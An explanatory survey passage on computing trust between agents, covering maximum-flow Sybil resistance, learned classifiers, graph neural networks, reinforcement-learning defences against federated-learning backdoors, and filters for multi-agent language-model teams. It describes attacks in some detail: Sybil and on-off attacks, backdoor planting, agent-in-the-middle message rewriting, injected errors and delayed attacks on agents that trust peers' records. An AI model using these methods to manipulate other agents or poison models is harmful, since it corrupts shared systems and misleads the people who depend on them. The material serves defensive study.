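Another asymmetric method treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust one agent places in another. The trustee's score is the largest flow the pipes can carry from the trustor to the trustee.

Suppose trustor T trusts A at level 5, B at 4 and D at 1. A trusts C at 3, and B trusts C at 4. An attacker, M, has done some honest work, so A and B each trust it at 1. M trusts D at 2.

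| Trustee | Routes from T | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 through A, 4 through B | 7 |
| D | 1 directly, 2 through M | 3 |
| M | 1 through A, 1 through B | 2 |

M now creates 50 Sybils, and all of them rate M and one another at 1,000. M's score stays at 2, because all flow from T to M and the Sybils must pass through the links from A and B, whose capacities add up to 2. No Sybil can score more than 2 either. By the same argument, if honest agents in any network have given a group links with a total capacity of K, no member of the group can score more than K, however many members it has and however they rate one another.

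The limit depends on honest agents placing their trust carefully. If M does enough honest work for B to trust it with 4, M's score rises to 5. A camouflage attack under this method therefore requires honest work. Bazaar, a system by Post, Shah and Mislove, applies a method based on maximum flow to online marketplaces and builds the network from past successful transactions. Colluders can trade with one another as often as they like, but those trades only add capacity inside their own group.

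The guarantee does not stop M from lowering other agents' scores. M can move its rating of D to a new identity that nobody else trusts, which cuts the flow through M to D. D's score drops from 3 to 1, and M, still at 2, overtakes it. Loiseau therefore distinguishes functions under which Sybils cannot raise an attacker's score from functions under which they cannot improve its rank. Maximum flow meets only the first standard. PathRank scores a trustee by the shortest chain from the trustor and counts strong links as short. It meets both standards because M can break only the chains that run through M, and these lead to agents that already rank below it. But PathRank considers only the best chain, so it uses much less of the evidence.

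The limit also applies to each identity separately, so the 50 Sybils in the example, with a score of 2 each, have 100 together. This does not matter if the attacker wants one website at the top of a search page, but it matters a great deal if every identity can claim some service. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) describes an agent that does 10 units of work for another and then reports that each of its Sybils has done 10 units for it. Each Sybil collects some free work, and when their scores are used up the agent creates more. Seuken and Parkes prove that, under some reasonable-looking conditions, every system of this kind has such a loophole.

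Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, dispute that proof because it does not define the attack's cost and profit carefully enough. They agree that under maximum flow the Sybils' combined score has no limit. To impose a limit, a system could reduce the capacity of the links that a Sybil's trust passed through by the amount the Sybil takes. All 50 Sybils would then share a capacity of 2.

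### What the protection costs newcomers

Maximum flow can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a new Sybil, because both score zero until someone whom the trustor trusts, directly or through others, links to them. The newcomer therefore has to find a first customer that will deal with it despite its score. If a particular trustor doesn't trust that customer, directly or through others, the customer's link leaves the newcomer's score with that trustor at zero.

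Newcomers face the same problem in EigenTrust. Kamvar and colleagues first simulated 20 good peers that always downloaded from the source with the highest score. One peer, a different one in each run, built up an early lead and would eventually have supplied almost every file it could offer. When they instead had peers choose sources with probability proportional to trust, and reserved a 10% chance for sources with a score of zero, the busiest peer's share of downloads fell to about 8%.

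The 10% of downloads reserved for newcomers lets them start earning trust, but Sybils can use it too. Suppose 20 honest newcomers share it equally, so that each gets 0.5% of downloads. If an attacker adds 980 Sybils, each of the 1,000 newcomers gets 0.01%, and the attacker gets 9.8% without earning any trust. The attacker can replace each Sybil as soon as that Sybil has cheated.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities harder to create, for example by asking users to read distorted text from an image. A network of software agents cannot easily use this test because it is designed to keep software out. Loiseau describes an entry fee, which also discourages whitewashing because a cheat has to pay again each time it returns under a new identity. Traupman notes that it is difficult to set a fee that prevents bad behavior without discouraging legitimate users. Honest newcomers also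 have to pay the fee before they have earned anything, while an attacker can recover it from a single large fraud.

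## The case for learning trust from past ratings

Statistical and graph-based methods depend on numbers that a designer has to choose. Huynh and colleagues picked FIRE's coefficients by judgement, and whoever runs an EigenTrust network decides how often the random walk returns to the pre-trusted peers. Supporters of learned trust models want to set such numbers from past data. With enough examples of trustees that did or didn't deserve trust, a training procedure can find the weights that best separate the two groups, as well as patterns that nobody thought to write into a formula.

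### Why hand-set weights travel badly

A car that receives a hazard warning from another car can judge whether to trust it by how many of that car's messages arrive, how often the two have met and how recently. *Trust Management in the Internet of Vehicles* (Voon, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) finds that conventional systems typically give each measurement a weight that stays the same when conditions change, often by taking a simple average. Cars meet often in a city and seldom on a highway, so a weight on past meetings that works downtown can make most cars on a highway look suspicious.

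Wang, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) note in *MESMERIC* that researchers weight the same measurements differently, so one vehicle can get several inconsistent scores. Someone also has to choose the score below which a vehicle counts as malicious. Siddiqui, Mahmood and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards a Machine Learning Driven Trust Management Heuristic* that a low threshold leaves malicious vehicles in the network for too long, while a high one expels honest vehicles.

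A weighted sum cannot capture some patterns. Liu, Zhang and Yan (2018), in *Predict Pairwise Trust Based on Machine Learning in Online Social Networks*, point out that two low values can indicate high trust when they occur together. Suppose x is 1 in heavy traffic and 0 on an empty road, and y is 1 if a car sends many hazard warnings and 0 if it sends few. Many warnings in heavy traffic (1, 1) and few on an empty road (0, 0) are both normal, while the other two combinations are suspicious.

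Suppose a car is trusted if w<sub>1</sub>x + w<sub>2</sub>y is at least θ. The quiet car on the empty road scores 0, so θ can't be above 0. The two suspicious cars score w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, so both weights must be below θ. The normal car in heavy traffic then scores w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>, which is less than 2θ and therefore less than θ, so the rule rejects it. No choice of weights avoids this, but a small decision tree gets all four cases right.

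Liu, Zhang and Yan make a related argument against computing trust from chains of trust. In a sparse network, few chains connect any two agents, but a learned model can also use other information, such as what the agents have reviewed.

### Classifiers trained on behavior

The simplest learned trust models are classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". Their inputs, called features, are usually measurements of a trustor and a trustee on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers who work on connected devices and vehicles use features like these:

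| Feature | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Packet delivery ratio | Messages that arrived ÷ messages sent |
| Familiarity | Contacts in common ÷ all the trustor's contacts |
| Timeliness | Time of the interaction ÷ current time |
| Interaction frequency | Interactions with this trustee ÷ all the trustor's interactions |
| Reward | Share of good interactions × e<sup>−(share of bad interactions)</sup> |

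The reward feature penalizes bad conduct more than a plain average does. Two bad interactions out of ten give 0.8 × e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 0.65.

Many kinds of classifier can use these features. A logistic regression learns one weight per feature. A random forest trains many decision trees and combines their votes. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. According to *IoT trust and reputation* (2023), researchers have used random forests to find devices that carry out "sinkhole" attacks, in which a device draws other devices' traffic to itself.

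Several of the features measure how close two agents are rather than how honest the trustee is, so an honest stranger scores lower on familiarity and interaction frequency than a captured sensor with many old contacts. A classifier can learn to ignore a misleading feature only if its training examples show which agents were honest.

### Where the labels come from

Each training example needs a label giving the right answer. Liu, Zhang and Yan describe three sources of labels for social networks. A company can publish its own records, but the only public set they found came from Epinions, a product review site whose users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. Researchers can also collect the trust lists that review sites display, which leave out distrust because the sites keep it private. Finally, researchers can survey people directly, but this is expensive, and the surveys so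 far had few participants.

Nobody can survey a sensor, and few networks of devices keep a record of which members were malicious. Many researchers therefore generate the labels with a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without knowing the right answers. Jayasinghe (2018), in *Trust Evaluation in the IoT Environment*, used records of 18,226 interactions among 76 devices at a computer networking conference in 2009. The method has four steps:

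1. Calculate five features for each of the 5,776 pairs of trustor and trustee.
2. Group the pairs with the k-means algorithm. It places a few centers at random, assigns each pair to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its pairs, and repeats until the centers stop moving.
3. Label the cluster nearest to zero on all features untrustworthy, and the cluster farther away trustworthy.
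4. Train an SVM on 80% of the labeled pairs, and use the other 20% to tune it.

Jayasinghe then compared the SVM with a weighted sum of the same features on about 3,000 pairs. The SVM recognized all 105 trustworthy pairs but accepted 12 untrustworthy ones. The weighted sum missed two of 107 trustworthy pairs and accepted two untrustworthy ones. The SVM therefore made 12 errors to the weighted sum's four, and all 12 were untrustworthy pairs it had accepted, the kind of error a security system most needs to avoid.

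Jayasinghe argues that the weighted sum did well because its weights came from the clustering step, and that hand-chosen weights would have done much worse. That may be true, but the comparison didn't include any hand-chosen weights.

Some algebra shows why a weighted sum can reproduce these labels so well. Suppose k-means finds an untrustworthy cluster with center u and a trustworthy one with center v. A pair with features x gets the trustworthy label if x is closer to v than to u, that is, if |x − v|² < |x − u|². Multiplying out gives

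(v − u) · x > (|v|² − |u|²) / 2

With two centers, u and v, k-means labels each agent by comparing a weighted sum of its features with a threshold. If u is (0.2, 0.1) and v is (0.8, 0.5), an agent is assigned to v when 0.6x<sub>1</sub> + 0.4x<sub>2</sub> > 0.42. The weight on each feature is the distance between the two centers on that feature, so a feature that splits the data into two distant groups gets a large weight even if the groups are equally honest. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly has only learned the k-means boundary.

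Attackers in the data make this worse, because a malicious device that usually behaves well falls into the trustworthy cluster and the classifier trains on it as an example of good conduct. Attackers can also move the boundary between the clusters. Suppose ten reliable devices score 0.9 on a single feature and ten unreliable ones score 0.3, which puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.6. An attacker then adds ten devices that never respond and score 0. The average of the lower cluster drops to 0.15 and the boundary to about 0.53, so another of the attacker's devices, which scores 0.55, now gets the trustworthy label.

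High accuracy on such labels is therefore weak evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues treated the same 76 conference devices as vehicles and labeled them by clustering. Their best classifiers had perfect precision and recall, flagging every vehicle labeled "malicious" and no others. Two of the vehicles had never successfully delivered a message to any other, so for some pairs of features their labels depended only on how often they had interacted. A vehicle with a broken radio would have looked the same. The researchers left tests against attacks to future work.

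*MESMERIC* turns Epinions reviews into data about 64 vehicles and also reports perfect precision and recall in its city scenario. One of its features is vehicle type, which is set to 1 for police cars and ambulances, 0.8 for public transport, 0.6 for experienced private drivers, 0.4 for novices and 0 for malicious vehicles. The input therefore contains part of the answer, and these values are set by hand, just like the weights the paper aimed to replace.

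Results are less consistent under simulated attacks. Voon and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained several classifiers to detect malicious vehicles from inconsistencies in their reported positions and speeds. The results varied considerably by type of attack.

### Guardian, a learned model of the whole network

GNN researchers avoid invented labels by training on real ratings that users gave one another. They hide some of the ratings and train the model to predict them from the rest. The model needs no hand-made features because its input is the network of ratings. It does need a good supply of ratings, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) points out that graph-based models can't function without known trust relationships.

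Lin, Gao and Li introduced Guardian, the first GNN for trust, in a 2020 paper of the same name. They objected that hand-crafted rules for passing trust along chains depend on expert knowledge and may not carry over to other settings. An earlier neural network, NeuralWalk, had learned such rules from data but needed too much computation for large trust networks.

Guardian starts by giving each user an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the user's position in the network. It then updates the embeddings in several rounds, called layers. Suppose user V has rated user U "Journeyer", the second-highest of four levels. Guardian converts the level into a list of numbers and attaches it to V's embedding to form a message from V to U. The same rating from a different user produces a different message. EigenTrust also takes the rater into account, but it uses a fixed rule, while Guardian learns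 from data how to combine the rater and the level.

Guardian models each user U separately as a trustee and as a trustor. It averages the messages from everyone who rated U into a "popularity" list, which represents how much others trust U, and the messages about everyone U rated into an "engagement" list, which represents how much U trusts others. In an example by Lin and colleagues, where trust runs from 0 to 3, four users rate E at 1 and E rates one user at 3, so E has a popularity of 1 and an engagement of 3. The example uses single numbers, but the model averages lists of numbers and then merges the two roles into a new embedding.

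After one layer, U's embedding contains information about its direct neighbors. After two, it also contains information about their neighbors, because the first layer updated the direct neighbors' embeddings too. All users share the same parameters, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the network.

To predict how U would rate a user it has never dealt with, Guardian joins the two users' embeddings and converts them into a probability for each trust level. Swapping the two users can change the prediction, which suits the task because trust often isn't mutual. During training, the penalty for each known rating is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct level. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training adjusts all the parameters to lower the average penalty.

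Lin and colleagues tested Guardian on the online community Advogato and on the PGP network, where people vouch for one another's encryption keys. Both networks have four trust levels. Guardian was up to 19.8% more accurate than OpinionWalk, which uses hand-crafted rules. It was about as accurate as NeuralWalk and up to 2,827 times faster. The comparison with OpinionWalk supports the case for learning more directly than any of the vehicle studies, because both methods had to predict ratings from real people.

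Guardian also has weaknesses that later designers tried to fix. It takes a plain average, so a false rating counts as much as an honest one. *TrustGNN* (2022) criticizes it for not explicitly representing chains of trust. Guardian also ignores when ratings were made, so it can use ratings from 2015 to "predict" one from 2012, which is impossible in practice.

### TrustGuard, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues designed TrustGuard to take account of time and to resist false ratings. It has four layers.

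The first divides the network's history into snapshots. Bitcoin-OTC has ten, each covering about six months. The model trains on earlier snapshots and predicts later ones, so it can't use later ratings to predict earlier ones.

The second layer works on one snapshot at a time. It builds messages much as Guardian does, with separate lists for the trustee and trustor roles, but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It calculates the weights as follows:

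1. Measure the similarity between an agent and each neighbor. TrustGuard uses cosine similarity, which is the product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.
2. Divide each similarity by the total for all the neighbors, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. Remove every neighbor whose share is below a threshold.
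4. Rescale the remaining shares so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a seller has three raters with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their shares of the total are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. With a threshold of 0.3, the third rater drops out, and the other two get weights of 0.53 and 0.47. A plain average would give the third rater a weight of 0.33.

The threshold applies to shares, so its effect depends on the number of neighbors. Ten equally similar raters each have a share of 0.1, and the formula as published would discard all of them. This should seldom matter in Bitcoin-OTC, where the average user receives fewer than one rating per snapshot, but it could matter for a seller with many ratings. An attacker could also add plausible-looking raters to push the honest ones below the threshold.

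TrustGuard's third layer combines the snapshots using attention, a technique that learns how much each snapshot matters for the prediction. It first adds a learned marker for each snapshot's place in the sequence. It then scores each snapshot by multiplying a transformed version of the agent's embedding from that snapshot by a transformed version of its latest embedding. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and uses them to compute the agent's final embedding as a weighted sum of its embeddings over time. An old snapshot can get more weight than a recent one if the training data support it, whereas the forgetting factor in a statistical model always favors recent evidence.

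The fourth layer joins the final embeddings of a trustor and a trustee and produces a probability for each trust level. On Bitcoin-OTC the levels are trust and distrust. Distrust is much rarer, so the training penalty weights the classes to make up for the imbalance.

### What the results on clean data mean

About 90% of the ratings on Bitcoin-OTC express trust, so a program that always predicts trust is right 90% of the time and useless. Wang and colleagues therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of all four possible outcomes:

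MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of trust and distrust ratings the model predicted correctly. FP is the number of distrust ratings it predicted as trust, and FN is the number of trust ratings it predicted as distrust. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.

The researchers trained each model on the first two snapshots and tested it on the third, then trained it on the first three and tested it on the fourth, and so on up to the tenth. The average MCC was 0.389 for TrustGuard, 0.351 for Guardian, and 0.346 for GATrust, another GNN.

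The MCC can be translated into errors with the help of another published measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of trust ratings and the share of distrust ratings that a model gets right. It was 0.693 for TrustGuard and 0.653 for Guardian. In a market with 900 trust ratings and 100 distrust ratings, these figures correspond to roughly the following results:

| Predictor | Distrust ratings caught | Trust ratings wrongly flagged | Accuracy | MCC |
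|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts trust | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% | 0 |
| Guardian | 35 of 100 | 39 of 900 | 90% | 0.35 |
| TrustGuard | 45 of 100 | 54 of 900 | 89% | 0.39 |

TrustGuard catches ten more distrust ratings than Guardian but also raises 15 more false alarms, and it still misses more than half of the distrust ratings. The chance of a distrust rating is 10% overall, about 45% when TrustGuard predicts distrust, and about 6% when it predicts trust. These predictions are useful for deciding which trustees to examine more closely, but they aren't enough on their own for deciding whether to send a stranger money.

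Most of TrustGuard's lead over Guardian comes from how it weights snapshots from different times. When Wang and colleagues gave every snapshot equal weight, the MCC was 0.357, barely above Guardian's. A fixed decay, like a forgetting factor, raised it to 0.370. That gain accounts for about a third of TrustGuard's lead, and learned attention adds about half. The learned weights mostly followed the number of ratings in each snapshot, so busy periods counted for more.

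Whether an agent gave or received a rating also matters. A version that used only the ratings an agent received had an MCC of 0.374, against 0.265 for one that used only the ratings it gave. Most of the information comes from what others report about an agent, as the statistical models assume.

TrustGuard can also make predictions about users who had no ratings in earlier snapshots, whom EigenTrust would score at zero. On these newcomers in Bitcoin-OTC, TrustGuard had an MCC of 0.463 and Guardian had 0.447, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The gap was clearer on Bitcoin-Alpha, a similar but smaller market, where TrustGuard had 0.384 and Guardian had 0.325.

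These tests compare GNNs only with other GNNs, not with the Beta score or EigenTrust, so they don't show how much a trustor gains by replacing a simple formula with a learned model. The GNNs also still need tuning. The best pruning threshold was 0.5 on Bitcoin-OTC and 0.3 on Bitcoin-Alpha, although both are markets where people trade bitcoin and rate one another. An operator in a new setting would have to find its own threshold, as it would with hand-set weights.

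Learned scores are also harder to explain than a count of good and bad outcomes. Wang and colleagues tried to make them clearer by displaying the weights that TrustGuard gave to each link and snapshot. They showed 20 people a small network in which one chain of links suggested trust and another suggested distrust. Without the weights, 75% were unsure what the trustor would decide, while with them, 90% correctly answered distrust. But the model's prediction was right in this example, so the study didn't test whether the display would help people notice a mistake.

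Later models draw on more kinds of data. Wang and colleagues built CAT to predict trust separately for each context, such as sports goods or clothing. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people trust their friends in every context. The data have labels only for overall trust, so CAT learns how trust in these contexts combines into overall trust. With a hand-written formula, someone would have to decide in advance how much a good record in one category should count in another.

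### Why similarity should expose false ratings

TrustGuard's defense relies on homophily, the tendency of similar agents to link to one another. An honest customer of a seller usually deals with some of the same people as the seller's other customers, so the customer and the seller have similar embeddings. An account that exists only to attack the seller has few such connections, so its embedding is less similar to the seller's and TrustGuard removes its rating. Unlike a majority filter, TrustGuard can keep a lone warning if it comes from a rater similar to the seller.

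Wang and colleagues give three reasons to expect this to work. A study of Epinions found that similar users were more likely to trust each other. Research on attacks against GNNs found that attackers tend to link their target to dissimilar nodes. Wang and colleagues also calculated homophily ratios of 0.90 for Bitcoin-OTC and 0.94 for Bitcoin-Alpha, well above the 0.7 threshold that an earlier study used to classify a network as homophilous.

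The ratios may show little more than that most ratings are positive, which would also be true in a market where people traded with partners completely unlike themselves. To two decimal places, each ratio equals the share of ratings in its market that express trust, which on Bitcoin-Alpha is 22,650 of 24,186.

Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether TrustGuard works on heterophilous networks, in which links mostly join dissimilar nodes. Many networks of agents could be like this. For example, an agent that buys translations may have little in common with the translators it needs to trust. If similarity is low for honest and false ratings alike, pruning can't separate them and may remove the honest ones.

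False ratings can also weaken the defense directly. TrustGuard's starting embeddings come from node2vec, which takes random walks through the network and gives similar embeddings to nodes that often appear on the same walks. If a false rating is in the network when node2vec runs, it adds a link between the attacker and the target and makes their embeddings more similar.

The other limit Wang and colleagues state is that they didn't test an adversary that knows the model's design and the whole network and calculates which links would do the most damage. They call their defense a heuristic and say that it needs a version with theoretical guarantees. The limit that maximum flow places on a group's scores is a guarantee of this kind.

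*TrustGCN* (Sun, Yang and Dai, 2020) found that ordinary graph networks catch crude fake accounts but fail when the fakes imitate real users. An attacker could likewise imitate a seller's customers by rating the same people they rate, at the same levels, before giving the seller a false rating. Where ratings are free, the attacker needs little more than time.

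## The case for learning trust while the agents work

A model trained on past ratings keeps the same parameters until someone retrains it. TrustGuard's snapshots of Bitcoin-OTC cover about six months each, so an attacker that found a weakness could exploit it for half a year. Supporters of online learning want a system to adjust its trust in each agent as results come in, so that an attacker loses trust soon after a successful attack.

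Proponents mainly argue that attackers adapt. If a defence rejects any contribution more than three times the usual size, attackers soon send contributions 2.9 times the usual size. Conditions also change when nobody is attacking. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) cites research on connected vehicles in which learned rules beat fixed plans when traffic patterns shifted. Language-model agents also make random errors. *DynaTrust* (2026) argues that defences with fixed rules wrongly assume an agent's reliability is stable, which leaves them open to sleeper agents.

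A Beta score also updates after every outcome, but its rule for responding to a bad outcome stays fixed. DynaTrust keeps the Beta distribution and makes trust rise slowly and collapse after one confirmed unsafe act, but its designers still chose how fast trust changes. Other systems go further and use rewards to learn how trust should respond to outcomes.

All of these methods need feedback on outcomes. A buyer knows whether the goods arrived, but ten agents that vote on a maths problem may never learn the right answer. Zhang and colleagues add that a debate produces only one visible result, the group's answer, so nobody observes how much each agent contributed.

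### Learning from a judge's marks

The simplest solution is to hire a judge. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) describe a team of agents in which each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.5. The team combines its answers using these scores as weights. A judge then gives the combined answer a reward r between −1 and 1, and each agent's score changes according to its contribution c:

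new score = old score × (1 + ηcr)

The learning rate η sets how much each update changes a score. Suppose η is 0.2, the team gives a wrong answer (r = −1), and one agent was responsible for half of it (c = 0.5). That agent's score falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and after ten such failures it is 0.17. An agent that had no influence on the wrong answer keeps its score of 0.5.

To find c, the system can calculate a Shapley value, which averages how much the reward changes when an agent's answer is added to each possible subset of the others. If the agents talk to one another, the system would have to rerun the discussion for every subset, so a language model estimates the contributions from the transcript instead.

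In the main tests, three of the five agents deliberately introduced subtle errors. On school maths problems, the trust scores raised the accuracy of a team of Llama 3.2 agents from 23% to 43%, and of a Qwen 2.5 team from 65% to 75.5%. But on open research questions, one team of Mistral agents did seven points worse with the trust scores.

This method can work even when most agents are dishonest, because a judge outside the team marks the answers. The judge must be able to recognize good answers, and the tests used GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than any of the agents. Such a judge could sometimes answer the question itself, although checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) gets its true outcomes from ten warm-up questions whose answers the system's owner already knows.

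The formula also penalizes an on-off attack only slightly. With the numbers above, if an agent alternates between ruining an answer and helping with one, its score is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99, every two questions. After 40 questions, its score has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.41.

### What a reinforcement learner observes, changes and is rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Over many rounds, it learns which actions lead to the most total reward. Learning from total reward suits trust decisions because their effects often come later. For example, a trustor that drops a suspicious agent loses that agent's work immediately but may avoid damage later.

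*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) applies this method to federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. In each round, every participating client trains the current model on its own data and sends an update to a server, which averages the updates. The server is the trustor, the clients are the trustees, and there are no raters.

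A malicious client can use its updates to plant a backdoor. In Palit's tests, the client stamps a small square on some of its training images and gives them all the same label. If the attack works, the shared model gives that label to any image with the square.

The learner observes three measurements of each client's update:

- how closely the update points in the same direction as the current model
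- how far its size is from the median size
- how much it changes the model's accuracy on a small set of images that the server keeps for testing

The server also uses Bayes' rule to track the probability that each client is malicious. Suppose this probability starts at 20%, and one round's measurements are three times as likely to come from a malicious client as from an honest one. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. Two more such rounds raise it to 69% and then 87%. If the client then sends an update that is three times as likely to come from an honest client, the probability drops only to 69%, so one good update isn't enough to restore trust. However, a client that alternates between the two kinds of update from the start stays between 20% and 43%.

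The learner can raise, lower or hold each client's trust score, which starts at 1 and multiplies the client's weight in the average. Palit also gives a formula that multiplies the score each round by 1 − 0.3A + 0.2C, where A measures how abnormal the client's update is and C measures how useful it is. If a client has A = 0.8 and C = 0.1 in every round, its score is multiplied by 0.78 each time and falls below 0.3 after five rounds.

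The reward increases with the model's accuracy and with penalties for malicious clients. It decreases with penalties for honest clients and with the attack success rate.

The learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. It then moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus 0.9 times its best estimate for the next round. If the reward was 1 and the best next estimate is 5, the target is 5.5, so an earlier estimate of 4 rises towards it. Over repeated updates, a benefit that arrives several rounds later gradually raises the estimate for the action that caused it.

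Palit tested the system on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Five of the ten clients took part in each round, and 20% of the participants were malicious. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen malicious client as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

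| Round | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Chance of ranking a malicious client as more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42% | 20% | 0.63 |
| 25 | 56% | 23% | 0.48 |
| 50 | 62% | 43% | 0.50 |

By the end, the system could no longer distinguish malicious clients from honest ones, and the backdoor worked 43% of the time. Some of the early rise in the attack success rate was expected, since a model that has learned almost nothing hasn't learned the backdoor either. But between rounds 25 and 50, accuracy rose by only six points while the attack success rate nearly doubled.

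Palit compared the deep Q-network with three other controllers, one of which chose its actions at random. All three ended with about 16% accuracy, against 61% for the deep Q-network, but their attack success rates were lower, at 27% to 36%. Neither result is strong evidence in a controller's favor, because a model that barely works is also hard to plant a backdoor in. The tests didn't include a server that trusts every client equally, or one that uses an established robust method such as taking the median of the updates, so they don't show whether the learned trust scores reduced the damage.

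The system did worst when the clients' data differed most from one another, with an attack success rate of 61%, compared with 44% when the data were very similar. Honest clients with unusual data send unusual updates, which makes them harder to tell apart from attackers. TrustGuard has a related problem in networks where honest agents are dissimilar.

The learner needs a trusted server with clean test images. Training it also requires knowing which clients are malicious and how often the hidden square works, because three of the four parts of its reward depend on one or the other. Both are known in a simulation, where the experimenter planted the attack, but not on a real server. An operator could train the learner in a simulation first, but it would then be learning about attackers the operator had imagined, which removes most of the reason to learn while the agents work. The simulated attackers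 also used one fixed method, although the design is meant for attackers that adapt. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (2025) does test three reinforcement learners against attackers that also learn.

### When rewards don't teach an agent to use the record

Rewarding good results may not even lead an agent to look at others' track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a question, two peers' answers to it, and the same peers' answers from five earlier rounds. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for correct final answers. When the peers explained their reasoning, the training raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on maths problems from 57% to 87%.

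The researchers then made the peers switch roles in the last round, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done badly, but the model trained with peers was still 81% accurate. It had learned to compare the two arguments and gave little weight to who had been right before. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 49%, below the 65% of a model trained without peers.

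Zhou and colleagues solved this by splitting the task. The model first sees only the history and names the more reliable peer, earning a separate reward if it is right. It then sees the question and the peers' answers. With this training, a model with 4 billion parameters did better than one about eight times its size that ignored the history. But whoever gives the reward has to know which peer is reliable. An agent that has learned to rely on the history is also easier to fool with a delayed attack, so the switch that barely affected the first model should mislead this one.

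### Judging messages from a model's attention

A trustor can judge each message as it arrives instead of waiting for outcomes. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, which does this by examining how a language model processes a message instead of prompting the model to assess it.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its "attention heads" give each token a weight that determines how much it influences what the model computes next. He and colleagues found that untrustworthy messages tend to receive more attention than ordinary ones, and that some heads react mainly to particular faults. They define six faults, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation: a message can be false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.

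To learn the patterns, they built a set of more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message has exactly one of the faults. A-Trust then works as follows:

1. A copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reads the task, the conversation so far and the new message.
2. For each of the 32 heads in each of the 32 layers, the system takes the weights that the last token gives to the tokens of the message and computes their geometric mean.
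3. It averages the results over the layers, which leaves 32 numbers, one per head.
4. Six logistic regressions, one per fault, turn these numbers into six probabilities.
5. If any probability is above the threshold for its fault, the system blocks the message.

He and colleagues set the thresholds to maximize the rates of correct decisions minus the rates of wrong ones. This treats blocking an honest message and accepting a harmful one as equally bad, so an operator that fears attacks more than delays would choose lower thresholds. The method is weakest on facts, where it catches 91% of false messages but also flags 33% of the others, so for borderline cases it uses another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check the facts with Google Search.

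The tests used four attacks. The agent-in-the-middle attack intercepts an agent's messages and rewrites them so that the team refuses the task. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions, AutoInject inserts errors into its messages, and NetSafe spreads misinformation. The table shows the results for four GPT-4o agents that could all talk to one another and answered physics questions from the MMLU benchmark (MMLUPhy). The agent-in-the-middle row gives the share of questions the team refused, and the other rows give the share of wrong answers.

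| Attack | No defence | Asking a language model to rate messages | A-Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 31.9% | 32.5% |
| Agent-in-the-middle | 89.7% | 38.5% | 15.9% |
| AutoTransform | 54.7% | 46.6% | 39.2% |
| AutoInject | 58.3% | 44.8% | 36.5% |
| NetSafe | 49.6% | 45.2% | 37.3% |

The error rates in the last three rows look worse than they are because the team gets about a third of the questions wrong even without an attack. AutoInject adds about 27 percentage points to the error rate without a defence and four with A-Trust. A-Trust takes 0.4 seconds per message, compared with 11.7 seconds when a model is asked for ratings.

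A-Trust doesn't need an honest majority, because it judges each message by its content. He et al. tested this with four Llama agents on the same physics questions. With one, two and three agents compromised, the agent-in-the-middle attack succeeded 23.5%, 26.1% and 28.4% of the time with A-Trust, and at least 94.6% of the time without it. Their text gives a figure below 25% for three agents, but their detailed results give 28.4%. The share of bad messages that A-Trust caught fell from 85% to 78%.

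The regressions stay fixed while the agents work, but the system keeps a running record of each agent's flagged messages. It removes an agent if more than 80% of that agent's messages over its latest 20 questions are flagged. In the tests, this removed every attacker and no honest agents, and it cut the success rate of the agent-in-the-middle attack to between 1% and 3%.

These attackers misbehaved all the time, though. Suppose an attacker corrupts half its messages, and the system flags 85% of the bad ones and 8% of the good ones. Only 46.5% of its messages are flagged, so the system keeps the agent. Each bad message would still have to get past the message filter.

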